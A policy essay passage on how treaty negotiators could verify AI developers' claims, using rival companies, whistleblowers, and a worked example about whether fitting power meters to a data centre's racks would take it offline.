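Negotiators can use competition between companies to test claims about things they can't measure themselves. They could ask Northgate and Openfield the same narrow question on the same day, in separate rooms, and request a number and the records behind it. They could then show each company the other's answer, with any secrets removed, and ask what was wrong with it.

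Checking one developer's claims against another's works best when the companies want different outcomes. Suppose Northgate would gain if users could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model in an hour, while Openfield would gain if it took an expert several weeks. Each would have a reason to find the flaws in the other's tests.

Two developers sometimes gain from giving the same answer. Inspectors who compare a site's chip-hours with its declared work will miss more hidden training if they assume too low a utilization. If Northgate and Openfield both said that utilization rarely exceeded 40 percent, their agreement would therefore be weak evidence. Negotiators should also ask Nvidia, which has a commercial reason to claim high utilization for its chips.

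Vijay Krishna and John Morgan reached a similar result in *A Model of Expertise* (2001), a mathematical study of biased advisers. Consulting a second adviser always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. The advisers in the model speak in turn and can't offer proof, so real companies that can show records could be more useful than the model implies.

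Competition can also lead developers to publish data. After OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the company's pretraining-loss trend in November, Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own and noted that developers rarely share such data. Negotiators got figures from two companies and a rival's criticism of Pachocki's proposed limit without anyone having to issue a legal demand.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal a project that outsiders didn't know to ask about. In 1992, while governments were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that Moscow had secretly developed a new class of nerve agents. Russia jailed him and later dropped the case. States didn't add such agents to the Convention's lists until 2019, so even an accurate warning may not change a treaty quickly.

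Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and staff interviews could verify a wide range of claims about AI. Interviews let inspectors choose the questions, whereas a whistleblower may never come forward. Staff and whistleblowers may know only part of a project or have a grudge, so inspectors should use what they hear to decide which records to check.

People also need to be able to speak safely. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticize the company. It dropped the terms after Vox reported them. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but a technician who noticed undeclared chips would have to rely on more general employment law. An engineer in China would probably face much greater danger, so whistleblowing may expose American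 violations more often than Chinese ones.

### Would an inspection take a site offline for a week?

Suppose inspectors want to fit a power meter to each of the 1,200 racks at Northgate's data center, and Northgate says this would take the site offline for a week. With 32 chips per rack at $2 per chip-hour, it would lose $12.9 million of computing. Negotiators could check the claim in several ways:

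| Source | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rack maker | How long a rack must be off | May not know Northgate's cabling |
| Maintenance records | Whether staff already service racks in turn | Northgate or its contractor holds them |
| Hourly grid data | How quickly the site restarted after past shutdowns | No use if the site makes its own power |
| Satellite images | Whether the site was running on one day | Too infrequent (Epoch lists seven high-resolution images of Horinger) |
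| Public supercomputer | How long the work takes in practice | Different equipment |
| Openfield | Whether it can switch off one rack at a time | It would also like fewer inspections |
| Northgate technician | Whether managers know the claim is false | May be afraid to speak |

Drafters could also check developers' claims against published research. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or nearly nine a day. The chips still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, so developers are clearly used to working around interruptions.

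If the rack maker said fitting a meter took two hours, ten crews working around the clock could finish in ten days with only ten racks off at a time. Northgate would lose 76,800 chip-hours, worth about $154,000. Its claim would then be wrong by a factor of more than 80, unless something prevented the crews from working rack by rack.

Northgate might reply that all its racks share a cooling loop that has to be drained first. The construction plans could confirm that, and a public institute could test the procedure on a similar system. If Northgate were right, inspectors could fit the meters during its next planned shutdown. If the evidence stayed mixed, a trial on 20 racks would settle the question for about $2,600 of lost computing, plus the crews' wages.

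### What only the developers know

No outside source shows how a company divides its computing among research projects. Dean and Larsen want companies to keep logs that would record this, but the companies would write the logs themselves. Outsiders also can't see how much of the research AI does or how well staff supervise their AI agents. Anthropic published its own figures for all three in September and plans to let embedded evaluators monitor them.

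Public test scores show some of the results of developers' research. Epoch AI used them to find that the best models began improving almost twice as fast around April 2024. But the scores leave out unreleased models, and they can't show which discovery caused an improvement or whether a developer has already made the next one.

Developers' plans are even harder to check. In the discussion started by backslashN, Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, would take about 1.5×10^27 operations. Nesov's earlier guess for a model of that generation was four times higher. Negotiators choosing between limits of 10^27 and 2×10^27 operations would need to know the real figure. A company can also change its plan after reporting it.

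Even full access would leave some questions unanswered. METR saw much more of Anthropic's data than it could publish, and both METR's evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were still unsure how to interpret much of it.
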